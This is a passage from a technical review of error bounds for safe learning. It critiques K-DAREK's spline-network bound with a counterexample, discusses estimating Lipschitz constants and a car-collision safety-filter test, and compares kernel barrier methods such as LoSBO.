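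Ataei and colleagues therefore derive a tighter bound for a special architecture, K-DAREK. Each input coordinate passes through its own small network, whose slope they limit by spectral normalisation. The outputs add up to a list of features ξ, and splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces) turn these features into the prediction. The splines join at knots, which are the features of selected training points. The error bound is

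u(x) = u_spline(ξ) + L_spline · L_net · Σ_i |x_i − τ_i|.

The first term covers the splines' error between knots and their measured error at the knots. The second covers the small networks. L_net is the limit on each network's slope, and τ_i is the nearest value of coordinate i among the selected training points.

The guarantee can fail because the nearest measured value in each coordinate can come from a different training point. Suppose the measurements are at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all with value 0, and the trained network ignores the second coordinate. At (0, 1), the first term is 0 because the features equal those of (0, 0), which is a knot. The second term is 0 because each coordinate matches a measured value. Yet a function with slope at most 1 can equal −1 at (0, 1). The simple bound would allow an error of 2 there.

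K-DAREK's formula assumes that any error at the knots comes from the splines, and therefore that the features are correct at those points. A Bayesian last layer makes much the same assumption. An upper bound on a network's slope does not prevent it from mapping different inputs to the same features.

K-DAREK takes little computation, requiring only a pass through the network and a search for the nearest knots, whereas training an exact GP takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ataei and colleagues report that K-DAREK is about four times as fast as an ensemble of spline networks and scales 8.6 times better than a GP.

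They estimate L from the training data, which weakens the guarantee further. Without noise, the steepest slope between measured points cannot exceed the true L and may be much smaller. A safe learner is especially likely to underestimate L, because a steep drop in safety may begin just beyond the inputs it has tried. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates for hard safety constraints, because the learner would have to take the measurements safely before it had the estimate.

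Ataei and colleagues also tested their bound in a simulation where a car had to reach a goal among other cars with unknown control policies. A safety filter used the bound on the learned dynamics to correct the planned actions. They report that the average collision rate fell from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent. This is a useful improvement, measured by directly counting collisions with a learned model, but a valid worst-case bound should have prevented all collisions caused by model error. In the remaining collisions, either an assumption failed or the filter could not find a safe action.

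LoSBO avoids K-DAREK's assumption about features by keeping the learned part out of the safety check. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) makes a similar separation. A deep network learns the policy, while a fixed kernel on the raw states supplies a barrier function that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The algorithm replaces any action that would violate the barrier condition. The safety guarantee allows a chosen probability of failure and still assumes that the system's transition probabilities lie in a known function space.

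With images, this separation loses most of the benefit of learned features. In the earlier example, a slight brightening and a small new obstacle each move an image by a distance of 1. If the obstacle can lower the safety margin from 0.5 to −0.5, L must be at least 1. LoSBO then has to allow for the same drop when the image merely becomes brighter, so it rejects the brighter scene even if a network has learned that brightness is harmless. Measuring distance between features would let LoSBO accept the brighter scene, but L would then depend on the features and, like the norm bound, grow as inputs merge.
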